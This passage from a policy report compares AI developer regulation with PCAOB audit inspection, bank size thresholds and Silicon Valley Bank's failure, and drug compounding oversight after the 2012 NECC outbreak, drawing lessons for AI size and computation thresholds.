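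The economic model omits safety, which helps separate commercial motives from safety ones. It shows that a developer can have good business reasons to open or close an AI model, however dangerous that AI model is. Meta's move from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, which Xu and colleagues cite as an example of changing openness, is therefore weak evidence about Meta's view of the risks. The economic model also omits some real motives for openness, such as Nvidia's interest in selling chips and Chinese developers' shortage of them.

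### Where the predictions disagree

Tsoy finds that competition can increase safety spending, whereas in the racing models, competition reduces it. Both results could hold because they concern different harms. If so, competing firms would get better at preventing errors that cost their customers money and spend less on preventing catastrophes. Cohere's framework emphasizes ordinary business risks, which fits the first part of that prediction. The frontier labs' weaker pledges fit the second, though they could have other causes. Testing the prediction properly would require separate figures for the two kinds of work, because a company's total safety budget could rise while its testing for weapons risks shrank.

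The models also disagree about the effects of open-weight competition. In Tsoy's model, it lowers the provider's fees and leaves its safety training unchanged. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer rival makes the leader take more risks. We could look at how closed labs' prices and testing times change after a strong open-weight release. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with falling fees. Testing times are harder to compare, because labs seldom say when they finished a model, and a more capable model may need longer testing anyway.

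Whether safety makes a model less useful is easier to measure. Tsoy assumes that additional safety training doesn't reduce usefulness, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues' result depends on a conflict between safety and usefulness. A developer could train the same model with and without its safety measures and compare the versions on ordinary work. Moonshot did part of this when it measured how its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material affected the model's hacking ability. If the cuts also made the model worse at everyday programming, the result would support Jagadeesan and colleagues. If they affected only hacking, Tsoy's assumption would be more plausible, at least for this kind of safeguard.

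In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, heavier duties for large firms should help smaller ones, but by the fixed-cost argument, the same duties would hurt smaller firms if they applied to everyone. The state laws are a poor test of this because so few developers are near the thresholds. Watching customers whose work often triggers refusals, such as security researchers, would be more useful. If they move to less closely watched developers even when prices are similar, the large labs are probably losing business because of scrutiny.

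Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that when one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. Anthropic assumed nearly the opposite when it loosened its policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing some of their training, so we could check whether xAI, Google DeepMind or Moonshot then took longer on their next models. This would be a weak test, because neither company had committed to staying slow, and the prediction applies only to promises that rivals believe.

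## Auditing: four giant firms, many small ones and inspection by size

For more than twenty years, American auditing has had a few giant firms, many small ones and inspections that depend on firm size. A company with publicly traded shares must hire an outside accounting firm to check its yearly accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. Inspectors find far fewer faults at the giant firms than at small ones, and hundreds of weak small firms quit when inspections began. But yearly inspections didn't prevent a huge fraud at a firm with a single audit partner, and no giant firm has lost the right to audit since 2002.

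### Who audits listed companies

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In fiscal 2025 they took 69% of the $18.7 billion in audit fees paid by companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). That share has stayed near 70% for two decades.

Their share of clients is smaller. Of 6,607 registered companies in 2024, EY audited 971, Deloitte 900 and PwC 719, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Is the Busiest Among the Public Company Audit Firms*. KPMG ranked below PwC, so the four together audited at most about half. Another 235 firms audited the rest.

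Large companies have much less choice of auditor. The Big Four audit about 90% of "large accelerated filers", companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). Even if the four split those clients equally, they would contribute 4 × 22.5² = 2,025 to the HHI, above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. For the whole market by fees, the same calculation gives only 1,190. The Big Four audit no SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a business. This leaves that niche to smaller firms, much as Carroll's theory of resource partitioning would predict.

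Auditing passes the first two tests for a barbell market, but it isn't clear that the middle is shrinking. Accounting Today's *Slow quarter for SEC audit clients closes rollercoaster year* notes that mid-sized firms have been merging, including Baker Tilly with Moss Adams and CBIZ with Marcum. Yet the Big Four's share of fees has hardly changed, and the ten largest firms' share of clients fell from 70% to 65% in a year, according to Accounting Today's *Big Four lose share of SEC audits*. Some of that fall was deliberate, because EY dropped more than 100 clients to improve its mix of clients.

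In Britain, mid-sized firms have gained a larger share of audits. In 2024, firms outside the Big Four did 40% of audits of "public interest entities" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers), up from 22% at the start of the decade. The FRC (2025), Britain's audit regulator, partly credits measures that promote competition. Its figures count audits rather than fees, so the share could also have risen because the Big Four dropped small clients.

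### From eight firms to four

Auditing had eight giant firms in the 1980s. Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young in 1989, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross the same year. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998, which left five.

One of the five, Arthur Andersen, audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 the Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstructing justice. Clients began leaving before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had almost no business left. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to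 do with Enron.

### How inspection by size works

For about 25 years before Enron's collapse, audit firms reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects the others at least once every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms, 14 of them on the yearly schedule, and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits.

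PCAOB inspectors choose which audits to review, read the auditors' working papers and interview the staff. If they suspect a fault, the firm can reply in writing before the PCAOB decides whether to publish the finding. The most serious findings mean the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, although the client's accounts may still have been correct. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months.

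The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives the share of inspected audits with serious findings. The 2024 figures for the last two groups and for all firms are estimates.

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% |
| Eight mid-sized firms, inspected yearly | 53% | 52% |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 67% | 61% |
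| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |

Foreign members of the six global networks, such as the Big Four's overseas firms, also mostly get an inspection every three years because they have few American-listed clients. Their 2024 rate was 26%, the same as for the six largest American firms combined. Belonging to a network with shared methods and training may therefore matter more than the number of American-listed clients.

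Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk and only some at random, so these rates probably overstate how often a typical audit fails. According to the PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data*, the inspected audits aren't a representative sample and the results aren't necessarily comparable between firms. The bias may be larger for big firms, because inspectors can look for the riskiest 64 of Deloitte's roughly 900 audits but have little to choose from at a firm with five listed clients. If so, the rates make the giants look worse relative to small firms than they are, and the real gap could be wider. But small companies often keep poor records, which makes them harder to audit well.

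### A sudden improvement and a weaker regulator

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections. EY improved most, from 28% to 5%, and credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for twelve years, doubts that better auditing explains all of this. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17%. The PCAOB had dated all four firms' previous reports the same day, but this time EY's came two months after Deloitte's and KPMG's. Kramer suspects that the board removed findings after firms complained, but admits that this is speculation. Rates also fell at BDO, to 34%, and Grant Thornton, to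 33%, so if inspectors did become more lenient, it was probably not only with the Big Four.

The PCAOB has lost some of its independence and money. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). In November 2026 it approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to accept. In August 2026 it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

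The PCAOB is still pursuing enforcement and has announced five new investigation units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). But under its new five-year plan, investigators will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). An auditor who skips required work may therefore be a low priority if the company's accounts happen to be right.

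The board is also redesigning its inspections. It has considered reviewing fewer individual audits and grading firms' quality controls instead (Bramwell, *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*). But its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has said the changes could lead it to inspect more audits, chosen partly using firms' own risk assessments (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). Either approach would make inspectors rely more on what firms say about themselves.

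### The small firms that left

The best evidence that inspection helps comes from its first years. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That is more than twice the number of firms that audit listed companies today. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation* (Fargher, Jiang and Yu) dates the exits in that study to between 2002 and 2004.

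DeFond and Lennox found that the firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided the profession's peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules. Reviewers and inspectors had criticised them more severely. DeFond and Lennox also followed the departing firms' clients to their new auditors, who were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that the client may not survive the coming year. DeFond and Lennox treat this as a sign of better auditing, because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid giving that warning.

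They conclude that the prospect of inspection drove weak firms out. The evidence on who left is fairly strong, because it uses several measures of quality. The cause is harder to establish, because the act changed many rules at once and auditors everywhere may have become more cautious after Enron. Still, the result complicates the usual worry about fixed compliance costs, because inspection reduced the number of small firms but seems to have removed bad ones more often than good ones.

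### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was small in that Benjamin Borgers was its owner and sole audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024), but it had hundreds of listed clients and was on the PCAOB's yearly inspection schedule in 2023.

In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023, or about 50 a month for one partner. Staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. At least 75% of the filings by its 369 clients that relied on the firm's work failed to meet PCAOB standards. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans.

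BF Borgers had enough clients to be put on the stricter inspection schedule, but a count of clients per partner might have shown that it couldn't possibly be doing the work. A published deficiency also isn't a ruling that a firm deserves a sanction. BF Borgers's fraud was exceptional, but poor inspection results were common among firms of its size. When another firm replaced it in the group of eight mid-sized firms, the group's deficiency rate barely moved, from 53% to 52%.

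### Who writes the standards

Before 2002, the accountants' professional association wrote American auditing standards. The PCAOB now writes those for listed companies, and the SEC must approve them (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*). But the PCAOB began in 2003 by adopting the association's existing standards, and its inspectors were still using one of them, on quality control, in 2025. The replacement takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), more than two decades after self-regulation ended.

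The Big Four's influence today is harder to trace. By law, only two of the board's five members may be accountants, but its chairman, Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. The 2024 version of the new quality-control standard required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their controls. In June 2026 the board proposed removing that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. This would help the giants, but representatives of smaller firms also doubted whether parts of the standard would improve audits, Logothetis said in *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*.

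### Too important to punish?

The SEC could close BF Borgers in a day because other firms could take on its clients. Losing one of the Big Four would be much more disruptive. Large companies can't hire an auditor that also sells them certain consulting services, so some might have only one or two firms left to choose from.

Since Andersen's collapse, regulators have punished the Big Four mostly with fines. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping clients evade taxes, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the criminal charge in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million after altering past audit work with the help of stolen PCAOB inspection plans. In 2022 EY paid $100 million because staff had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had misled investigators about it. EY's fine equals about 3% of an average Big Four firm's current annual audit fees.

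The cases aren't quite comparable, even though the difference in treatment looks like hesitation. The owner of BF Borgers directed the fraud there, whereas closing KPMG or EY would have put thousands of innocent people out of work. Regulators can also impose penalties between a fine and closure. In 2004 an SEC judge barred EY from taking new listed clients for six months because it had a business relationship with a company it audited. Such a ban hurts a giant firm without forcing its existing clients to leave.

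### What carries over to AI

The PCAOB's size threshold changes how often it inspects a firm, but no firm that audits listed companies is too small for inspection. The American AI laws exempt smaller developers from most duties. If governments tested every developer near the frontier, they could follow the PCAOB and test the largest more often. DeFond and Lennox's results suggest that some careless developers would leave the market rather than face testing.

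Enforcement would be harder in AI, though. Listed companies need an audit from a registered firm, so a ban ends an auditor's business with them. An AI developer needs no such registration, and one that leaves the American market can still publish weights that Americans download. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model the way a new auditor can redo a bad audit.

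Frontier labs may be easier to punish than the Big Four in one respect. Many customers can change models faster than a large company can change auditors, and if a lab closed, its rivals could rent the computing power it had used. A regulator would have more reason to hesitate if one lab were far ahead of the others or if essential services depended on its models.

Under Illinois law, large frontier developers will choose and pay their own auditors from 2028, which is a familiar weakness of auditing. Nobody yet inspects those auditors as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms, and their standards will be less settled than those in accounting. Inspection on the PCAOB's scale is also expensive. The PCAOB's proposed budget equals about 1.9% of American audit fees, and the same share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue would be about $2.5 billion a year.

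## Banking: size thresholds and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Since 2010, American banks have faced stricter rules once their assets pass certain thresholds. Many have slowed their growth just below those thresholds, and some have merged to get well past them. Silicon Valley Bank grew so fast that some of the rules for large banks did not yet apply to it when it failed in March 2023 with $212 billion in assets.

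### Has the middle shrunk?

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at nearly all American banks. The country had about 18,000 insured institutions in the mid-1980s, and the FDIC (2026) counted 4,238 in August. The number fell by 184, or 4%, in the year to March 2026, according to FRED's *Balance Sheet* (2026). Most of the decline is due to mergers. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that 36 institutions merged into other banks in the second quarter of 2026, one failed and four opened.

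Around 15 banks have more than $250 billion in assets each. Together they hold over half of the industry's assets, and the four largest hold about 40%. Roughly 140 regional banks, with $10 billion to $250 billion each, hold somewhat more than a quarter. The other 4,000 or so are community banks, which hold about 15%.

Banking has giants and a great many small firms, but most of the firms it has lost were small, and the number of mid-sized banks has grown. In the mid-2010s, about 100 of the country's 5,900 banks had more than $10 billion in assets, according to Treasury News Network. About 150 do now, while the number of smaller banks has fallen by nearly 30%. Inflation accounts for some of this shift, because it pushes banks past a fixed dollar threshold. Regional banks' share of assets has slipped from roughly a third, partly because several of them grew too large to be counted as regional.

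### The lines at $10 billion and $50 billion

Congress set the main thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, lists the rules that began at $10 billion: examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a cap on the fees banks collect on debit card payments, and annual stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn. At $50 billion, the Federal Reserve supervised banks more closely, and they faced tougher capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for how they would be wound up if they failed. Stricter versions of some rules began at $250 billion.

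In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion but let the Fed apply that supervision to banks above $100 billion. The Fed and two other regulators then sorted large banks into four categories. The Federal Register's *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019) shows that the categories depend on size and other signs of risk, such as reliance on short-term funding.

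There is no specific size at which a bank's failure starts to endanger the whole system. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) explains that each bank is only slightly larger than the next one down, and that banks differ in many ways besides size. A dollar threshold is clear and easy to check, but a bank's costs jump when it crosses the threshold.

Suppose the duties at $10 billion cost a bank $20 million a year, including lost card fees. In the second quarter of 2026, American banks earned 1.37% a year on their assets. At that rate, a bank just under the line earns $137 million. Just over the line it earns $117 million, and it has to reach about $11.5 billion before its profit returns to $137 million:

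($137 million + $20 million) / 0.0137 ≈ $11.5 billion.

If the duties cost $40 million, a bank has to reach $12.9 billion. Few banks would choose to stop between $10 billion and that size. A bank can stay below $10 billion or buy another bank to grow well past that range, and each purchase also removes a firm from the market.

### What banks do near a threshold

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) used an event study, which measures how share prices respond to news about a law, and found that investors expected higher net costs for banks above the thresholds. Banks just below the thresholds then grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest on some loans.

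Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti studied bank growth around the $10 billion threshold in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*. After Congress announced the new rules, banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits less quickly. They then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Nicoletti, quoted by Treasury News Network, says an acquisition spreads the fixed costs of the new duties over more assets.

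Banking Exchange's *10 bil threshold is a hurdle* describes bankers who were preparing to cross $10 billion in assets but were in no hurry to do so. First Midwest, one of the banks near the threshold, had $9.1 billion in September 2014.

These results show that thresholds change banks' behaviour, but not that they eliminated mid-sized banks. About 50 more banks have passed $10 billion in assets since the mid-2010s, so the threshold probably delayed many banks without stopping them.

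The number of rules that a size threshold triggers at once seems to matter. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring*, examined large banks from 2016 to 2023. The old framework imposed all its rules at $50 billion, while the new one added a few at each of several thresholds. After the change, banks became less likely to cluster just below a threshold.

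Some banks also have less reason to avoid a requirement because they benefit from it. American banks with more than $500 million in assets had to have an outside audit until 2026, when the FDIC raised the threshold to $1 billion. *Bank Audit, Regulatory Costs and Strategic Growth* (Vijayaraghavan and Wu, 2021) found that banks near the $500 million threshold slowed their growth too, but the effect was weaker among banks with high borrowing costs. A likely reason is that an audit reassures lenders, which is worth more to a bank that pays a lot to borrow.

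### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture funds that backed them. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that its assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, while the industry's grew by 29%. Its customers were raising record sums from investors and depositing the money. By the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large banks, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

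The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, mostly mortgage bonds issued by government-backed agencies. Such bonds almost always pay out in full, but their market value falls when interest rates rise. The bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity had a book value of about $91 billion and an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point would cut their market value by about 6.2%, or $5.6 billion. A two-point rise would cut it by about $11 billion, equal to most of the bank's $13.7 billion of core capital. Accounting rules let the bank value these bonds at their original cost, so on paper it had more capital for its size and risk than the average large bank.

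The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review lists the bank's directors and managers first among the causes of its failure. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing the assumptions in their model. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. When the bank failed its own liquidity tests later that year, they switched to easier assumptions.

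On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together that was about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March.

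### Slow supervisors and lighter rules

The Fed assigns banks to supervision teams by size. In July 2018 it raised the threshold for its large-bank group from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Between 2017 and 2020, scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by over 40% while it grew. One standard measure for regional banks made its funding look stable, even though its deposits were in large, uninsured accounts.

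The bank joined the large-bank group in February 2021, and its supervision team grew from about 8 people to 20. But the new team inherited ratings that described a well-run bank, which made a downgrade harder to justify, and it did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to address its weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it. By then supervisors had found many of the bank's problems without making it fix them, and it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

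The Federal Reserve also compared the rules that applied to the bank with those it would have faced without the 2018 law and the changes that followed:

| Requirement | Actual rules | Without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| First Fed stress test | Due in 2024 | 2020 |
| The bank's own stress tests | Ended after 2018 | Yearly and mid-year |
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Not yet in force | Full requirement; the bank would have had about 83% of it in February 2023 |
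| Losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of capital | Counted; core capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1% |

The last two differences depend on another threshold, $10 billion in foreign exposure. The bank had more than that, so the stricter rules would have covered it, but the Fed concedes that the bank might have stayed below the threshold to avoid them.

### Did the 2018 changes matter?

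The Fed's figures suggest that the old rules might not have saved the bank. To meet the full liquidity requirement in February 2023, it would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets, roughly a third of the first day's withdrawals and a tenth of the total expected over two days. Its core capital ratio would have been 10.4%, still well above the minimum, and the old rules also ignored losses on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity. In its review, the Fed accepted that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), but said they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

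The better argument for the old rules is that they would have applied earlier. The bank would have faced stress tests from 2020, while it was still growing rapidly, and might have bought different bonds. Nobody can test that claim on a single bank, and the Fed's staff had less than seven weeks to review their own institution's performance.

A newer review puts more of the blame on supervisors. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned it from Starling, an outside firm. Its first report, in September 2026, found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 but did not act, and that the 2018 law did not cause their inaction, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* describes a risk-averse culture in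 which it was unclear who made decisions. The second report, in November, found that supervisors did a great deal of work but did not resolve the main problems, and blamed the division of authority between the Fed's board and its regional banks.

*SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) points out that the first report assessed three earlier government reviews, so it adds little independent evidence. In a February letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators object that Bowman voted for the deregulation in question and may be trying to shift the blame. A June letter on the same site alleges that Starling has a significant conflict of interest.

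The disagreement is partly about timing. By March 2022 the bank had been in the large-bank group for a year, so the higher threshold can't easily explain why supervisors were slow after that. But most of its growth had already happened under lighter supervision, and it already owned the bonds that would lose value. The threshold changes probably made the problem harder to catch early, and supervisors then missed their last good chance to limit it.

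*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed is now planning further changes, under which banks will have to be bigger before tougher standards apply. Bowman has also criticised categories that depend only on assets and ignore a bank's business and risks, according to American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates that problem, but it is also a warning against raising the thresholds.

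### What carries over to AI thresholds

Delay could be a more serious problem in AI than it was in banking. The state AI laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million in February does not count as large until the following January. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after K3, and a developer at that pace could release several models before then. Testing a model before release would avoid the delay, but Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings show that testers also need the power to make a company act on the results.

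AI developers are more likely to avoid the computation threshold than the revenue one. A fast-growing company would rarely turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million, when even a $20 million safety programme would cost only 4% of that. Keeping a training run just below 10²⁶ operations could cost much less than losing customers, especially if efficient design makes up for the missing computation. If developers behave like banks, adding duties in several steps would reduce the temptation to stay just below a threshold.

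What a fixed threshold covers also changes over time. Inflation and economic growth push more banks over a dollar threshold, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Fed is preparing to adjust some of its thresholds every five years. In AI, more efficient training lets capable models fall below a fixed computation threshold, so regulators may need to lower it, whereas bank regulators raise theirs.

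The biggest difference between banking and frontier AI is that people can copy software but not a balance sheet. A bank's loans and deposits stay on its own books, so its assets are a rough measure of the damage its failure could do. Silicon Valley Bank could not take in $100 billion more in deposits without becoming a much larger bank, and its regular reports showed the growth. An open-weight model can spread widely through other companies without making its developer any larger. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC took control of it the same day, but no authority could take control of every copy of a downloaded model.

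## Drug compounding: small producers outside the approval system

In the United States, a drug manufacturer needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each product, but thousands of pharmacies can mix drugs to order without it. In 2012, contaminated injections from one of those pharmacies killed 64 people. In response, Congress created a stricter category for large-scale mixing but made joining voluntary. About 100 facilities have joined. Ordinary pharmacies have sold copies of weight-loss drugs to perhaps a million people.

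### Three sets of rules

In compounding, a pharmacist mixes a drug, perhaps to leave out an ingredient that a patient is allergic to or to make a liquid for someone who can't swallow pills. *Drug Compounding* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, explains how the rules for pharmacies differ from those for manufacturers and for "outsourcing facilities", a category that Congress added in 2013.

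| | Manufacturer | Outsourcing facility | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval for each drug | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Federal manufacturing standards | Apply | Apply | Don't apply |
| Prescription for a named patient | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Main inspector | FDA | FDA | State pharmacy board |

The FDA's *Registered Outsourcing Facilities* (2026) listed 98 outsourcing facilities on 10 August. The FDA expects 87 in the 2027 fiscal year, only eight of them small businesses, according to Lachman Consultants' *503B Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026). The multinationals Hikma and Fagron run several outsourcing facilities, so the category is in the middle by oversight more than by size.

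Pharmacies are harder to count, but around the time of the outbreak a trade group estimated that 7,500 specialised in compounding. Their output is even less clear, since only one state told GAO it collected figures on prescriptions or volume. By contrast, in 2025 the FDA reminded more than 5,400 drug establishments to report the amounts they had made, according to the FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

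### The New England Compounding Center

The New England Compounding Center (NECC), a pharmacy in Framingham, Massachusetts, sold preservative-free methylprednisolone acetate, a steroid that doctors inject near the spine to relieve back pain. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2013) linked an outbreak of fungal meningitis to three contaminated lots of the drug. NECC had shipped them to facilities in 23 states, and about 14,000 people may have been exposed, according to Live Science's *Meningitis Outbreak Grows to 169 Cases, 14 Deaths*.

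CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives the final count as 753 people ill across 20 states, 64 of whom died. Michigan had 264 of the cases. About half of the patients had meningitis, and most of the others had infections in or around the spine. Roughly one in 19 people exposed fell ill, and roughly one in 12 of those who fell ill died.

NECC could grow so large because the rules relied on a prescription requirement that was easy to get around. Pharmacies sometimes mix drugs based on past orders, before prescriptions arrive, and some supplied doctors' offices with stock for immediate use. NECC turned these practices into mass production. Federal prosecutors later charged that it had shipped drugs on prescriptions for invented patients, including a "Michael Jackson" and a "Diana Ross".

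Regulators had several chances to stop it. The FDA inspected NECC in 2002 after patients reacted badly to its injections, but early the next year federal and state officials agreed that Massachusetts was better placed to act. The state pharmacy board proposed a public reprimand in 2004. NECC's lawyers warned that the company could lose its licences in other states as a result, and in 2006 the board settled for an agreement without formal discipline. The FDA sent a warning letter that December and in 2008 promised another inspection, but didn't return before the outbreak. In July 2012, Colorado told the Massachusetts board that NECC was shipping drugs without prescriptions. The board took no action, and by then clinics had been using the contaminated steroid for two months.

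Some of this was neglect, but the FDA's authority was also in doubt. In 1997 Congress had set the conditions under which pharmacies could compound drugs without FDA approval, including a ban on advertising particular compounded drugs. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban in 2002 without deciding whether the other conditions survived. One appeals court held that they didn't and another that they did, but neither ruling covered Massachusetts. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO report lends support to drive to regulate drug compounding by FDA* (2013) reports that the FDA had to regulate differently in different parts of the country, which stretched its resources and lengthened its inspections.

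NECC appealed to clinics because some doctors preferred a preservative-free steroid for injections near the spine and because its prices were low. Victims' lawsuits alleged that a Nashville clinic had switched to NECC to save money. A clinic could confirm that NECC had a state licence, but the licence didn't show whether its vials were sterile. Because the board had dropped the reprimand, buyers also had less warning of NECC's earlier problems.

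### The voluntary tier

The Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013 kept most of the 1997 conditions and created a legal category called outsourcing facilities. A company that registers one can sell sterile compounded drugs without prescriptions, but it has to follow federal manufacturing standards, report adverse events and accept FDA inspections. A company that doesn't register remains an ordinary pharmacy and needs a prescription for each patient.

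In principle, another NECC would have to register or break the law. Registration also helps a company win hospital business. The federal audit *Most Hospitals Obtain Compounded Drugs From Outsourcing Facilities*, by HHS OIG, found that most hospitals used these suppliers. Hospitals employ pharmacists who can tell the categories of supplier apart, so hospitals are better placed than most buyers to reinforce the rules.

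Registered facilities still have many problems. Of the 98 on the August list, the FDA had inspected 58, and inspectors recorded significant objectionable conditions at 55 of them. Those are observations, not final rulings, but at least six of the facilities received warning letters. The FDA hadn't inspected the other 40, although 27 of them had registered more than a year earlier. Some of the 40 may not have been in production, since the FDA waits to inspect a facility until it is making and distributing drugs.

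It isn't clear whether ordinary pharmacies do better or worse. HealthLeaders reported that in early 2013 the FDA inspected 31 pharmacies that looked risky and found multiple serious sterility problems, including unsuitable clothing and too little testing for microbes. Because the FDA chose these pharmacies for their risks, its findings can't be used to estimate how common such problems are among pharmacies in general.

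In 2013, GAO concluded that the FDA's authority was unclear and advised Congress to clarify it. By the time of GAO's 2016 audit, the FDA had inspected compounders more than 300 times, which led to warning letters and recalls. Most states were satisfied with their communication with the FDA, but some industry groups complained that the FDA took too long to finish its guidance. Fewer than a fifth of states had specific rules for compounding by doctors and other non-pharmacists.

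### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Compounders normally can't mass-produce copies of marketed drugs, but the rules loosen during a shortage. Outsourcing facilities may copy an approved drug only while it is on the FDA's shortage list (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026). In 2023, demand far exceeded supply for two GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss, semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound), and many compounders began making them.

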